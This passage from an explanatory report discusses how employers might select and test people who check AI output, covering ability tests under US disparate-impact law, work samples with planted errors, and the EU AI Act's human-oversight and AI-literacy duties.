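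It is also unclear whether the traits that matter for puzzles are the ones that matter at work. In a code-reading task, need for cognition correlated at only 0.04 with how well students handled advice. If its correlation with catching errors were that low, choosing checkers from the top half on this trait would gain less than 1 point.

### Ability tests and American discrimination law

Ability tests can exclude some groups more than others. In the United States, racial groups differ in their average scores on many such tests, although individual scores overlap a great deal. Suppose one group averages half a standard deviation lower than another. If the pass mark is the higher-scoring group's median, 50% of that group and 31% of the other pass. If the pass mark admits only the top tenth of the higher-scoring group, about 4% of the other group pass. Raising the pass mark increases the gain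 in errors caught, but it also lowers the second group's pass rate relative to the first's.

This can be illegal even if the employer doesn't intend to discriminate. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers disparate impact, and the law firm Constangy's *The Big Ten* explains that this means a neutral policy can make an employer liable for discrimination. Once workers show that a test has a disparate impact, the employer must show that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve the same purpose with less effect on the group.

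Since 1978, employers have used the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures to assess such effects and to show that a test is valid. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the guidelines cover promotion and other employment decisions as well as hiring, so they could also apply to choosing reviewers from existing staff. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, a group's pass rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. In the illustration, this ratio is about 62% at one pass mark and 37% at the other, so both fall short.

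Federal enforcement has become much weaker. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, announced that it would end disparate-impact investigations, according to a letter from Congressman Bobby Scott to its chair. The Justice Department has since argued that employers' selection procedures are "presumptively job-related", according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. Former EEOC leaders replied that the department relied heavily on an opinion signed by only one Supreme Court justice, and that the court has long upheld disparate-impact claims.

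The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive rules in the 1978 guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency projected a final rule for November 2026, effective January 2027, and that other agencies could continue interpreting the guidelines as before. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

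None of this repeals Title VII, and the law firm Littler points out that disparate-impact claims remain available under federal and state law. DLA Piper's *US federal* advises employers to keep monitoring their tests for unequal effects. An employer who used a reasoning test to choose people to check AI output would run less risk of a federal investigation than a few years ago, but workers could still sue.

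The employer would then need evidence that the test predicts who reviews AI output well. An experiment with seven puzzles and a rigged chatbot is poor evidence of who would do so in a claims department. The employer could test its own reviewers and see whether those with higher scores catch more errors, but it would need about 85 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Few organisations have that many people doing the same checking job.

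### Testing people on the work itself

A work sample avoids much of this guesswork because candidates do a piece of the job. A hospital might give each candidate 60 AI-written summaries alongside the patients' notes, plant errors in half of the summaries, and ask which ones the candidate would sign. Candidates should have the same search tools they would use at work.

The hospital has to score candidates on both right and wrong summaries. The table uses two imaginary candidates, Ines and Jonas, to show why. Its last two rows apply their results to 1,000 summaries at work, 50 of which are wrong.

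| Result | Ines | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught, out of 30 | 24 | 18 |
| Right summaries rejected, out of 30 | 12 | 3 |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Errors caught at work, out of 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Right summaries rejected at work, out of 950 | 380 | 95 |

Ines catches more errors than Jonas, so she would score higher on a test made up only of wrong summaries. At work, she catches ten more errors but rejects 285 more correct summaries. She is the better choice only if missing an error does more than 28.5 times as much harm as rejecting a correct summary, which is true in some jobs. An employer should estimate that ratio before choosing a pass mark, because d' doesn't account for how much harm each kind of mistake does.

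Short work samples are unreliable. If a candidate would catch 60% of errors in the long run, luck typically moves their score by about 19 points in either direction on a test with seven planted errors, and by about 9 points on a test with 30. The 20-point difference between Ines and Jonas in errors caught could be luck, but the 30-point difference in correct summaries rejected is much less likely to be.

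Results from the programming students give a rough limit on what a work sample could achieve. The students rejected 14% of the wrong recommendations on average, so the better half can't have rejected more than 28% on average. Choosing that half by their results would have raised the average by at most 14 points. The gain would have been smaller on new problems, because some of those students were lucky, but it could still be more than the 6 points in the hypothetical trait example.

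The planted errors have to resemble the ones the AI makes. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most swapped digits but missed most errors that they could spot only by knowing the accounting rules, so employers who test candidates on a sample full of typing mistakes would choose the wrong people. The sample should also include omissions, since practice at noticing one kind of failure did not help Bahner and colleagues' students with another. Experts also need to check the summaries that are supposed to be right. Otherwise a candidate who spots a real error that the hospital missed will lose a point.

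A bigger problem is that candidates know they are taking a test. They look for errors harder than they would in normal work, and in this sample they find one in every second summary. The result shows how people perform when they are suspicious, which may not predict how they perform after hundreds of good summaries in a row. An employer could reduce this problem by planting occasional errors in reviewers' normal work. Airports already do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Staff should know that this happens, though not when, and someone has to remove every planted error before it can do harm. At one planted error a week, it takes more than half a year to collect 30 results.

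A work sample also counts as a selection procedure under American law, and some groups may still do worse on it than others. But an employer can defend it more easily than a set of number puzzles because it closely resembles the job.

An off-the-shelf test of skill in working with AI would need similar evidence. Its scores should predict how well people tell right AI output from wrong on real tasks months later, and do so better than a test of subject knowledge alone. Self-rated AI literacy is not a good substitute because it can go with overconfidence. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* is not a good substitute either, because it measures reflective reasoning in general.

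### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes organisations responsible for the competence of the people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. These oversight rules do not usually cover an employee who checks a chatbot's draft of a marketing email.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The European Commission's *Article 14* summarises the requirement that companies developing high-risk systems build them so that people can oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and remain aware of automation bias.

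The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", along with the necessary support. It sets no test or pass mark. Authority and support matter because no selection test can provide them. A reviewer who spots an error but needs a supervisor's approval to act on it, or who has two minutes per case, may let it through anyway.

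For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by matching faces on camera against a database, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. If each person catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, 16% get past both, compared with 40% for one person. That is a much larger improvement than choosing better scorers brought in the hypothetical example. But two people comparing the same similar faces will often make the same mistake, so the real figure would be between 16% and 40%.

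Awareness of automation bias may do little to reduce it. In Bahner and colleagues' study, most students who had been warned that their aid could fail still overlooked the first fault it missed. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act, by focusing on developers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many cases a reviewer must handle each day.

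Organisations often have only weak evidence that their overseers are competent. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who is responsible for overseeing a system, but not whether they can tell when it is wrong. Results from a work sample would be much better evidence, although the EU AI Act doesn't require one. Even competent overseers can't guarantee that errors will be corrected. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

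These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The amendments did not change the requirement for competent overseers, which appears in the 27 July 2026 version of the law reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. They also call for European Commission guidelines on applying both articles, which could clarify what counts as competence.

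The amendments did weaken Article 4, which covers AI literacy and applies to all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual, according to the text reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and was a burden, especially on smaller companies.

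A general course on AI may therefore be enough for Article 4, but not necessarily for Article 26, which requires the particular people who oversee a high-risk system to be competent.
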